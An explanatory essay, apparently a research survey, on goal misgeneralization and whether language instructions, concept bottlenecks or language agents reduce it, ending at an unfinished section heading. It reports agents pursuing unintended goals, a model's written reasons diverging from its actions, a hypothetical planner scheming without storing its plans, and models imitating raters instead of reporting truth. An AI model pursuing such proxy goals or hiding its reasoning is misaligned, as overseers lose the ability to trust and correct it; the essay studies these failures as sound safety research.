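# Can language abstractions reduce goal misgeneralization?

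## What goal misgeneralization is and where language can enter an agent

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the training signal was correct. AI safety researchers study it because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stops working. One proposed remedy puts language between the training signal and the agent's behaviour, in the form of instructions, explanations, named concepts, or goals and reasons written as text. Whether this helps depends on how the failure arises and where language enters the agent.

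Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. A reward is a number that scores what the agent does, and training adjusts the policy towards behaviour that collects more reward. Distribution shift means that the situations an agent meets after training differ from those it trained on.

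### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The game resembles Sonic but is much simpler. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

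In such a game, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" call for the same behaviour. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, exploited this. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on fresh levels with the coin at a random but reachable spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles and still ran to the end of the level. They generally ignored the coin, though they sometimes ran into it by accident. (The name "goal misgeneralization" came with the version that the group published in 2022.)

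How often this happens depends on what one counts. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training at the same scale and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters. The trained agent would also jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

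Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran probably the cleanest check of whether the agent was pursuing the coin. They made the coin invisible, and the agent's reward hardly changed, so it had not been steering towards the coins it collected.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. As that percentage rose, agents less often skipped the coin and went to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2% was enough to prevent the failure. Shah and colleagues got a similar effect by varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of each level, after which agents went for coins anywhere.

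Koch and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow gem, was given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It always went for the star, except when it occasionally got stuck. A third was rewarded for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key, including keys it could never use.

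### Two definitions and what they leave out

Koch and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a reward R scores badly on R after a distribution shift because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. They call R′ the agent's "behavioural objective". They attribute a goal to an agent when describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, and do not claim that the network explicitly represents the goal.

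Shah and colleagues keep that behavioural reading of a goal and add a condition. In the test setting, the agent must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal but consistent with another. They count a system as capable of a task if it needs only a small amount of tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch, and they call this definition provisional.

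Their version also drops the restriction to reinforcement learning. One of their cases is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each dialogue included questions about exactly two unknown variables. Given 6 + 2, Gopher output the question "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt included the intended goal as a plain written instruction to give the value once all variables were known, but Gopher still followed the pattern in the examples.

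The extra condition separates goal misgeneralization from capability failure. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. The agent showed goal misgeneralization when they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. It navigated the obstacles well but followed the bot into one penalty after another, doing far worse than random movement even though it could observe its own past rewards.

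Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which a wrongly specified reward function gives undesirable behavior a high score. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback given in training is correct, and the misbehavior scores badly. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. That would be goal misgeneralization if human raters in training would have marked such an answer down. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, and one of the model's developers guessed that ratings of such answers were noisy. Shah and colleagues leave open whether this was goal misgeneralization.

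### Why a correct reward is not enough

A reward can only correct behaviour in situations that occur during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalise this in a short proof. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels are "separating", meaning that pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce reward under the intended goal. A policy that behaves perfectly in ordinary levels but pursues the proxy goal in separating ones loses at most 1 in each separating level, and so at most α on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, but stops within some tolerance ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can end on this policy and still count as successful.

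The proof shows that the failure is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. In the group's grid-world versions of the tasks, ordinary training failed until separating levels made up about 10% of the total, both in the keys-and-chests task and when the cheese was usually in a corner. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. In an alternative method, an adversary selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. With the cheese usually in a corner, this method needed 1% or less. These results assume that separating levels are available and that the reward in them is reliable. Language is of interest mainly where that assumption fails.

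In the limiting case, no training levels separate the possible goals. Suppose a robot sees a large red cube and a small blue cube in every training episode and earns reward for picking up the larger one. Size and colour are confounded features, meaning they always occur together, so the training signal is the same whichever one matters. At least four goals fit the data perfectly.

| Goal | Training: large red, small blue | Separating test: large blue, small red |
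|---|---|---|
| Take the larger cube | large red | large blue |
| Take the red cube | large red | small red |
| Take a cube only if it is both large and red | large red | neither |
| Take any cube that is large or red | large red | either |

Infinitely many scoring rules fit the training data. Suppose a robot scores each cube as a × size + b × colour, where size is +1 for the larger cube and −1 for the smaller, and colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue. In training, the large red cube scores a + b and the small blue one −(a + b), so the robot chooses correctly whenever a + b is positive. In the separating test, the large blue cube scores a − b and the small red one b − a, so the robot chooses the large blue cube if a is greater than b and the small red one if b is greater than a. Training requires only that a + b be positive, which doesn't determine whether a or b is greater.

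More episodes of the same kind don't help a learner tell whether the goal is colour or size. One that starts with odds of two to one in favour of colour will still have those odds after ten million episodes, because each episode is equally probable under either goal. A single rewarded episode with a large blue cube and a small red one would change the odds, because the correct cube would depend on which goal is right.

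The same gap exists when people supply the feedback. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one, because the box has to hold toys. Each comparison conveys at most one bit, and a reward model (a learned function that scores behaviour in place of a hand-written reward) can fit all the comparisons by using colour. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports work on three robot learning tasks in which reward models learned the wrong features even from many comparisons. Demonstrations have a related problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) argues that if a person's demonstrations show no concern for some feature, a robot cannot tell from them alone whether the person truly doesn't care about it.

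The missing information can be tiny. Armstrong and colleagues gave an algorithm unrewarded images from CoinRun levels with the coin moved, and it produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right". A human could then select the intended reward by choosing between two pictures. With that one bit and some further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary and 71.70% is well short of perfect, but the result shows how little information a sentence such as "the coin is what counts" would have to supply. The method also depended on having images in which the coin was no longer at the wall.

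### Which feature the agent settles on

When the training data are consistent with several goals, something other than the data determines which one the agent learns. In imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's actions, the classic version of this problem is causal confusion, in which the policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's actions for their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, it then brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to attend to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

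De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator, in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one without, but drove about half as far (145 units of distance against 269) and collided nearly twice as often. Ordinary validation would not have caught this problem. Their remedy is to intervene. Setting the brake light by hand and watching what the expert does would show at once that the light is irrelevant. A car that can't brake is arguably a capability failure rather than a misdirected goal, but the mechanism is the same as with the cubes.

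Learners tend to break these ties in favour of whatever is easiest to learn. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that when several cues predicted the label equally well in training, networks adopted them in a consistent order, for instance colour before orientation. Its explanation is that far more of a network's possible parameter settings correspond to simple cues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model can rely on a less predictive feature because it is easier to extract from the input.

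In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) describe the trade-off in terms of description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to record the data once the rule is known. In the cube example, "red" and "larger" both predict every label, so the data take the same number of bits under either rule, and the rule that is shorter to state wins however long training continues. If one episode in a hundred broke the pattern, the colour rule would need extra bits for each exception, and with enough data a more complicated size rule would eventually give the shorter total description. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the group found that neural networks moved from simple to complex features as this account predicts.

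Which features count as easy is not obvious. Koch and colleagues found that agents in the gem maze favoured colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained image-based agents in mazes but found that they generally favoured shape. Their study, the most systematic so far, ran over 100 training pipelines of one or two stages and tested the agent from each on more than 250 pairs of objects. The agents chose fairly coherently between unfamiliar objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would pick more often. Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. A model with 57 fitted parameters, shared across all agents, predicted preferences from the training history alone, and it carried over from one-stage pipelines to two-stage ones. So the goal an agent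 acquires is partly predictable, at least for the one network design, algorithm and kind of maze tested, with a single training run per pipeline.

### Four places for language

In the cube example, "pick up the larger cube" contains the information the reward lacks. An engineer can put that sentence into the system in four places, which differ in how easily information can bypass the words.

The most direct way for language to enter an agent is as an input. An instruction-conditioned policy receives an instruction along with its observations, such as camera images. The instruction can clarify what another input leaves ambiguous. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) paired demonstrations that left part of a task unclear with instructions that specified that part. The combined policy beat a policy with demonstrations alone by 5%, and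 by 3% when the instructions were also ambiguous. These gains are modest, and some success rates in the experiments have error margins above two points.

Here the policy can ignore the language, because the network also receives the image directly. If the same sentence accompanies every training episode, it carries no information, and a policy that ignores it and grabs the red cube gets full reward. Researchers have since tested this possibility with text-instructed agents in CoinRun. Varying the instructions forces the policy to use them, but does not by itself ensure that it learns their intended meaning. If "larger" always goes with the red cube and "smaller" with the blue one, the policy can learn the two words as names of colours.

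Language can also serve as a training signal that the agent doesn't need after training. Hwang and colleagues ask annotators to give a reason with each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". A fixed language model turns the reason into a direction in the system's representation space for robot behaviour, and the method splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference. One variant requires the remainder to be equal for the two behaviours being compared, while a looser variant only requires it to matter less.

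The remainder is deliberately kept in the reward to capture whatever the reason leaves out, and another term in the training objective stops the explained part from taking over entirely. The reward can therefore depend on things the words don't describe. It can also depart from the words because the component that places behaviour in this space is itself learned, and mathematically it could use the "large box" direction to represent redness. The group used a robot experiment with cubes to examine whether this happens. In other systems, training on language leaves only a language-shaped representation, meaning internal features formed by predicting or matching text. Words need not be present when such an agent acts, so its decisions need not pass through them.

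A concept bottleneck is the strictest arrangement. The system first converts its observation into values for a list of human-named concepts, such as "size of left cube" and "size of right cube", and a second stage chooses the action from those values alone. If colour is not on the list, it can affect the decision only through the values of the listed concepts. For example, if the first stage gives large red cubes a size of 0.93 and large blue ones 0.91, the second stage can use the difference to distinguish the colours. Researchers call this leakage. For the bottleneck to work, the list also has to contain the right concept, and the first stage has to have learned "size" from examples in which size and colour varied separately.

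Finally, an agent can write down its own goals or reasons. For example, before it moves, it writes "the task is to pick up the larger cube; that is the blue one", and then acts with that sentence as an input. People can read and correct such text more easily than a number inside a network. But the part of the system that acts usually still has the image and the habits it learned in training, so the written sentence and the arm's movement can have separate causes. Suppose the red cube was always the larger one in training. When the blue cube is larger, the agent might write about size but reach for the red one. It might also choose the red cube first and write a sentence about size afterwards, which nobody could detect from the text during training.

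## The case that goals expressed in language generalize as intended

If an agent has only ever seen large red cubes beside small blue ones and is told to "pick up the larger cube", optimists about language expect it to reach for a large blue cube the first time one appears. Their reasons concern how engineers build language-using agents, how much a sentence conveys compared with a reward, and what a model pretrained on text has learned before anyone gives it a goal.

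### A goal stored as readable text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the argument from architecture in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and keeps files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. When the agent observes something, the model summarizes it and the program adds the summary to the beliefs. The program then passes the beliefs and desires to the model and asks for a plan, which the agent carries out.

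Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 around the language model GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a written backstory that gives an occupation, relationships and goals. The system records what the resident observes, and the model picks out the important and relevant entries, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes, although nobody had rewarded the agent for doing so. By the evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

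Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that goals misgeneralize because a trainer who rewards one feature also rewards whatever accompanies it. Sometimes the agent mistakes a means for an end. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world full of monsters, where shields protected it from attack. The agent kept collecting shields after it was moved to a world without monsters. The agent that hoarded useless keys after training in mazes where keys were scarce made the same kind of error.

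In other cases two properties overlap and the agent follows the wrong one, as when Koch and colleagues' maze agents chose targets by colour rather than shape. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

A language agent is supposed to avoid both errors. Its goal, "open the chests", sits in a file, and the model reads that sentence together with a description of the current room whenever it makes a plan. In a room with two chests and nine single-use keys, it can work out that seven keys are of no use. As for colour and shape, the designer can simply say which one matters, even if the two never come apart in the agent's experience. Set out in steps, the argument is:

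1. Reward training produces wrong goals because correlated features earn the same reward.
2. A language agent gets its goal from a sentence and doesn't have to infer it from reward.
3. The program around the model makes the agent plan from that sentence.
4. The model interprets the sentence correctly in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.

The two philosophers conclude that giving agents their goals in words "effectively eliminates worries about reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization". This conclusion, together with the claim that people can read and check such agents' plans, lowers their estimate of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, given human-level AI, from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions. They chose the sizes of these reductions to illustrate the argument and did not base them on measurements.

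In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter disputed the claim that the program determines what the stored sentences do. BabyAGI, an early language agent, keeps a list of tasks, and someone could wrap that list in code that stores the opposite of each task and flips it back on retrieval. The file would then contain "Do not write a poem" while the agent wrote one. The philosophers answered that stored sentences needn't keep their ordinary meaning. They said that the architecture of any particular language agent determines how its text translates into goals, and that anyone who knows the architecture can work out the translation, which in this case is to negate every sentence.

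That answer works for BabyAGI because the reversal happens in a line of code that people can read. But most of the translation from sentence to plan happens inside the language model, through billions of learned parameters. If a model treated "open the chests" as "gather keys" only in rooms full of keys, the surrounding code would look normal, and the obvious way to find the problem would be to put the agent in such a room.

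The commenter agreed with the paper about the keys. In a quick test, the commenter explained to GPT-4 that any key opens any chest and works only once, and GPT-4 then described taking only two keys. The commenter guessed that language agents would misgeneralize only where the language is ambiguous.

I find the step from sentence to plan weaker than this exchange suggests, because the planner is itself a trained system.

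Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list InstructGPT among their own examples of goal misgeneralization, on the grounds that it learned to be helpful regardless of harm. Every language agent uses a model of that kind to plan. Similarly, Gopher followed the pattern of the sample dialogues even though its prompt stated the intended goal in plain words.

The paper considers a more dramatic version of this worry, in which a future "GPT-10" has goals of its own and works them into its plan for a Valentine's Day party. The paper's reply is that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. A critic in the forum discussion objected that a capable model could guess it was in a loop, for instance because its prompt listed the ideas it would have tried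 first and explained why each had failed. The critic added that the model could work out the same plan again at every call without ever storing it.

The critic also expected developers to train the underlying models by reinforcement learning to make them better agents, and developers now do this routinely. This weakens the second step of the argument, because reward then shapes the component that interprets the goal, and correlations in the training tasks can affect that interpretation.

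The hardest case in the paper is a deep-sea mining submersible that, while out of contact with its operators, finds an unknown intelligent life form harmed by the mining. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that the agent might keep mining, and that this could be called a form of goal misgeneralization. They add that a human might do the same, and that the agent would at least leave readable reasons. The problem here is the instruction, because whoever wrote "extract minerals" did not anticipate such creatures.

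### Reward and language as two codes for a task

Starace's *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, presents an argument that applies to any agent with a task description among its inputs. It treats goal misgeneralization as a result of causal confusion. Interventions like those of de Haan and colleagues can help, but they are hard to carry out when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. More varied training data can also break a correlation, but this is unreliable unless the correlation is known. The thesis therefore concentrates on describing the task better. Its code includes agents for BabyAI, a simple grid world with instructions such as "go to the key".

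In this account, a requester has a task in mind and expresses it in a code, such as reward or English, and the agent acts on that code. A code loses information when two different tasks have the same expression. This can happen because the code is too limited, as with a language that can't express negation, or because the speaker leaves things out, as when someone says "go to the block" without mentioning breathing or leg muscles. If two tasks have the same reward, the agent may learn the wrong one.

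Entropy puts a number on this. It is the average uncertainty about which of several outcomes will occur, and for outcomes x with probabilities p(x) it equals

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For the same amount of engineering effort, Starace expects that

H(reward code) < H(language code) ≤ H(task).

The first inequality has not been proven, but it is expected to hold because a reward is a single number, whereas a sentence combines many words, and because people find it more natural to describe a task than to design a reward for it.

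A small example shows what is right about the inequality. Suppose a robot's training scene always contains a large red cube, a small blue cube, a ball and a ring. The requester wants one of four things, each with probability ¼, so the entropy of the task is 2 bits.

| Task | Object that earns reward in training | Exact instruction | Loose instruction | Does taking a large blue cube earn reward? |
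|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the larger cube | large red cube | "the larger cube" | "the big red cube" | yes |
| Take the red cube | large red cube | "the red cube" | "the big red cube" | no |
| Take the ball | ball | "the ball" | "the ball" | no |
| Take the ring | ring | "the ring" | "the ring" | no |
| Entropy of the code | 1.5 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.81 bits |

The training reward has three possible outcomes, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so it carries ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The exact instruction carries the full 2 bits. The half-bit difference comes from the choice between size and colour, which arises half the time and takes one bit to settle. So far, the example supports the thesis.

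The loose instruction is no better than the reward because it mentions both properties without specifying which one matters. Many people would still describe the cube in front of them this way. A single reward from an episode with a large blue cube does distinguish size from colour, though it carries only 0.81 bits. One code can therefore have more entropy than another and still be worse at separating the confounded goals.

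Entropy also counts differences that have nothing to do with the task. If the requester chooses at random between "take" and "grab", the exact instructions have an entropy of 3 bits, which is more than the task has. Starace allows several expressions for the same task, so the upper limit in the inequality doesn't hold as written. Mutual information repairs it:

I(task; code) = H(task) − H(task | code).

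The last term is the uncertainty about the task that remains for someone who has received the code and can decode it. Changes of wording that carry no information about the task don't affect the result, which never exceeds H(task). For goal misgeneralization, the relevant figure is the uncertainty that remains about whether size or colour matters, given that the requester wants one of the two cubes. In the example, this is 1 bit after the training reward or the loose instruction, and 0 bits after the exact instruction or the single separating reward.

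This also casts doubt on the idea that reward falls short because it is a single number, since a yes or no was enough once a large blue cube appeared. A sentence such as "the larger one, even if it's blue" has the advantage that it can cover cases nobody has produced yet.

The weaker premise, that the training signal needs outside help, is well supported. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* argues for it in the case of image classifiers, such as one that identifies birds by the background of the picture. Correcting such a classifier requires information beyond the labelled images, and labelling the misleading features can take nearly as much work as labelling the images did. Writing a sentence takes far less work. But someone has to suspect the background before they can write that it doesn't matter, and a designer who knows about a confound could often instead add a few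 training episodes that separate it from the intended goal.

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* (2023) makes a similar case for language models. Its method has people write comments on summaries and computer code instead of making binary preference judgments. The post's text changed after a reader pointed out that it cited work on goal misgeneralization to support a claim about specifying goals. The two problems are also easy to confuse in the entropy argument. A richer code lets a designer state the goal more exactly, but an agent given an exact statement can still learn to pursue something else.

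### Concepts that pretraining has already supplied

Stating a goal exactly is of little use if the agent has to learn from scratch what "larger" means. The argument from shared concepts is that a model pretrained on text starts with most of the distinctions people care about, because words mark them. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that language "pre-packages abstraction" for human infants by giving them a ready-made way to divide the world into objects and relations. They ask whether artificial agents could benefit in the same way.

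Two early results provide some evidence that language shapes what an agent represents. Andreas and colleagues gave agents written goals while pretraining them on expert behaviour, and the agents later did better at new tasks that came without any text. Lampinen and colleagues had agents describe objects while learning to pick the odd one out. These agents outperformed others that hadn't practised describing objects, even though the test required no language. Whether language also makes an agent prefer the intended feature over a confounded one is a separate question.

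The theoretical backing comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth illustrates in *Alignment By Default* (2020) with the example of a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest's behaviour, but nothing in it would correspond to "tree" in any simple way. In contrast, many neural networks trained for prediction have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

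Wentworth's explanation is that most details of a tree make no difference far away. The exact positions of its molecules can't help anyone predict what happens across the valley, because noise along the way wipes out that information. A network with limited capacity does better to keep a short summary of what does matter at a distance, so different networks should arrive at much the same summaries. According to the hypothesis, people also use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

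If that is right, an agent can select its goal from concepts it already has. For example, selecting one concept in a pretrained model with simple internal features for 10,000 everyday concepts would take log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. An agent that starts with random weights has to learn to detect coins from pixels, and "run to the right" is much easier to learn. Pretraining could remove much of that advantage. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a similar design, in which a fairly simple optimizer "points" to a representation of human values inside a larger model of the world, but it describes this as far from a sufficient plan for safety.

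Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values, but only a 10–20% chance that, if they do, ordinary training on data about what people want would produce a system that pursues those values. Such data is always a proxy for what people value. It has to be accurate enough for the learner to find the human concept useful, but noisy enough that the learner can't do better by modelling how people collected the data. He allowed that no data may meet both conditions. He has since clarified that his claim about natural abstractions concerns the things people value, and that he is agnostic about whether "human values" as a whole are one. Training a system to pursue a concrete object, such as a coin or a cube, should be easier than training it to pursue human values.

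One objection is that networks need abstractions because they can't track every detail, so a system with far more capacity, or with a very different internal vocabulary, might do without them. It could predict people's approval well from patterns that match no human concept, as long as there were people to observe. In a setting without people, those patterns might no longer agree with anything a person would approve of. For trees and other everyday objects, existing networks are evidence against this, since quite different designs have learned similar features.

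For the cubes, the more pressing difficulty is that the wrong goal usually has a word too. "Red" is as ordinary a concept as "large", and "the right-hand end" is as ordinary as "the coin". Pretraining makes both goals in each pair easy to select, so the choice between them stays open until a sentence specifies the intended goal or an episode requires different behavior for each. Shared concepts make an exact instruction easier to follow, but the model still needs the instruction.

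### What each argument predicts in a separating test

If an agent is told to take the larger of two cubes, a large blue one and a small red one, all three arguments predict that it will take the blue cube. They also predict that a CoinRun agent told to get the coin will turn back from the wall to fetch it, but they differ on what would change these results.

If the program makes the agent plan from its written goal, changing that goal should change what the agent does. An experimenter could change "larger" to "red" in the goal file while leaving the agent's memories of large red cubes alone. The agent should then switch to the small red cube. If it reached for red under either goal, that would count against the claim.

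The corrected information argument predicts that the wording matters. For agents that can already decode the words, "the larger cube" should help, while "the big red cube" should work no better than reward alone. Adding words about the table or the gripper should make no difference. Under Starace's proposed test, the agent has misgeneralized if it takes the small red cube more often than the large blue one when instructed to take the larger one.

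If shared concepts help goals generalize as intended, an agent built on a text-pretrained model should choose the blue cube more often than one that learned its words during training, given the same instructions and episodes. That advantage should shrink if the experimenter replaces "larger" with an invented word for a grouping that no language names, because pretraining would have supplied no concept for the agent to select.

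## The case that language moves the ambiguity instead of removing it

An instruction can settle which goal an agent should pursue only if the agent knows what the words refer to. The agent has to learn this from examples, and sceptics argue that those examples can be as ambiguous as the reward was. If every coin the agent has seen was at the right-hand end of a level, it can't tell from those examples whether "coin" means the coin or the right-hand end.

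### Four meanings of "coin"

Suppose a CoinRun agent starts with no vocabulary. Its instruction is "get the coin" in some levels and "stay at the start" in others. The agent earns reward only for following the instruction, so it can't ignore the text. The coin is always at the right-hand end, and no other object is as far right. The agent would then earn full reward in training under any of the four meanings below.

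| Meaning of "coin" | Training: coin at the right-hand end | Test: coin halfway along, gem a little further on |
|---|---|---|
| the round gold object | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| the right-hand end of the level | goes to the coin | runs past both to the end |
| the object furthest to the right | goes to the coin | goes to the gem |
| the round gold object if it is at the right-hand end, otherwise the nearest monster | goes to the coin | goes to a monster |

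The designer could add a definition, such as "a coin is a round gold thing". But if the agent learned "round" and "gold" in the same levels, where nothing else was round or gold, those words could also refer to the right-hand end of the level. Any further definition needs more words, which raise the same problem. The regress stops only at a word the agent learned from examples in which its possible meanings referred to different things. A few levels with the coin elsewhere would provide such examples, but those levels would have corrected the reward without any text.

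The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem in 1960. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits won't settle it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI and concludes that sharing words with a system doesn't establish that it shares our concepts. One of its examples is an image classifier that learned "wolf" as a name for the snow behind the wolves.

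Children nevertheless learn about 60,000 words by the age of 18. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) shows when an ideal learner can learn words by dropping any meaning that doesn't fit when the word is used. In the simplest case, a wrong meaning fails to fit with probability q each time the learner hears the word, independently of the other times, so it survives n occasions with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 occasions, but if q is 0, the learner never rules it out.

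Blythe and colleagues show that such a learner can cope even with infinitely many candidate meanings, as long as it can rank them by plausibility, even very weakly, and each wrong meaning sometimes doesn't fit the occasion. When two meanings always fit the same occasions, the learner can only use the ranking to choose between them. People would immediately dismiss the monster meaning of "coin", but "the right-hand end" is harder to dismiss because it is as ordinary an idea as the coin and probably easier for an untrained network to learn.

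A more radical version comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past use of "plus" fits addition, but it also fits "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The monster meaning in the table is the equivalent of quus for coins. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models, treating the training data as the past use.

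They argue that appealing to a trained model's disposition to add doesn't settle how it will handle new numbers, because past cases don't show whether it is disposed to add or to "quadd", which gives the same answers on those cases but different answers on some new ones. Kripke's answer was that a community keeps correcting its speakers. A model under test has only a fixed list of past judgments and gets no such correction.

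Kripke's doubt is broader than the sceptical case about agents requires. It applies equally to people, who mostly agree on sums, and it concerns what makes an answer correct, whereas the designers of CoinRun already know what a coin is. But it still applies to testing, because an agent's correct response to an instruction in a finite set of new situations rules out some meanings and leaves others.

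The best reply to the regress is that an agent can learn "coin" outside the confounded task. A word occurs in many tasks, and a confound in one of them is unlikely to hold in all the others. This gives language an advantage over reward, which usually comes from the task at hand. Sceptics answer that text alone teaches how "coin" relates to other words, such as "metal" and "money". The agent still has to link the word to something in its camera image. If it learns that link from the confounded episodes, it can tie the name to a place, as some robots appear to do.

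### When two goals fit every training situation

Even an agent that understands every word might adopt the wrong goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether training can guarantee that an AI honestly reports what it believes. They also prove a general lemma about goal misgeneralization.

The lemma concerns an intended goal and a wrong goal that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In some new situation, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal performs very badly on the intended goal. If training can produce any agent that behaves optimally in the training situations, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

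An agent that optimally pursues the right-hand end of every level is also optimal at getting the coin in training, where the coin is always at that end. It therefore counts as fully capable in training, and training may produce it. When the experimenter moves the coin, the agent runs past it.

The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that training does not favour any of the agents that behave optimally in training over the others. The experiments with mazes and visual cues found that real training does favour some goals over others. The lemma also describes perfectly optimal agents, which real ones are not. In the lemma, "may" means only that the developers can't rule an outcome out, so it would hold even if the wrong agent turned up once in a million runs.

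For questions put to the AI, Friedl and colleagues assume a shared language in which each question refers unambiguously to one thing in the world. This assumption favors the optimists. Their impossibility result about honesty therefore doesn't depend on the regress, and it would still hold if the problem of word meaning were solved.

How the training procedure uses the words determines whether language changes the set of goals that fit. As with the cubes, an instruction that never changes doesn't change the set, and varied instructions rule out only the goals that ignore them. If no training level has a coin halfway along, a sentence such as "get the coin, even if it's halfway along" doesn't shrink the set, because an agent that obeys it behaves the same in training as one that ignores it.

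If an agent already understands that sentence, the sentence can still make training more likely to produce an agent that wants the coin than one that wants something else. This is the strongest answer to the lemma, and it depends on how pretrained models generalize. The entropy argument doesn't provide this answer, because that argument concerns only how exactly a designer can state the goal.

When people give the feedback, the set also includes the goal of giving answers those people would approve. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both fit the training data. The two goals lead to different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes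 predictable mistakes during training, then under some technical conditions every agent that is optimal in training will imitate the engineer. Written feedback has the same problem, because its writer can overlook the same bugs.

### Whether a model acts on what it can state

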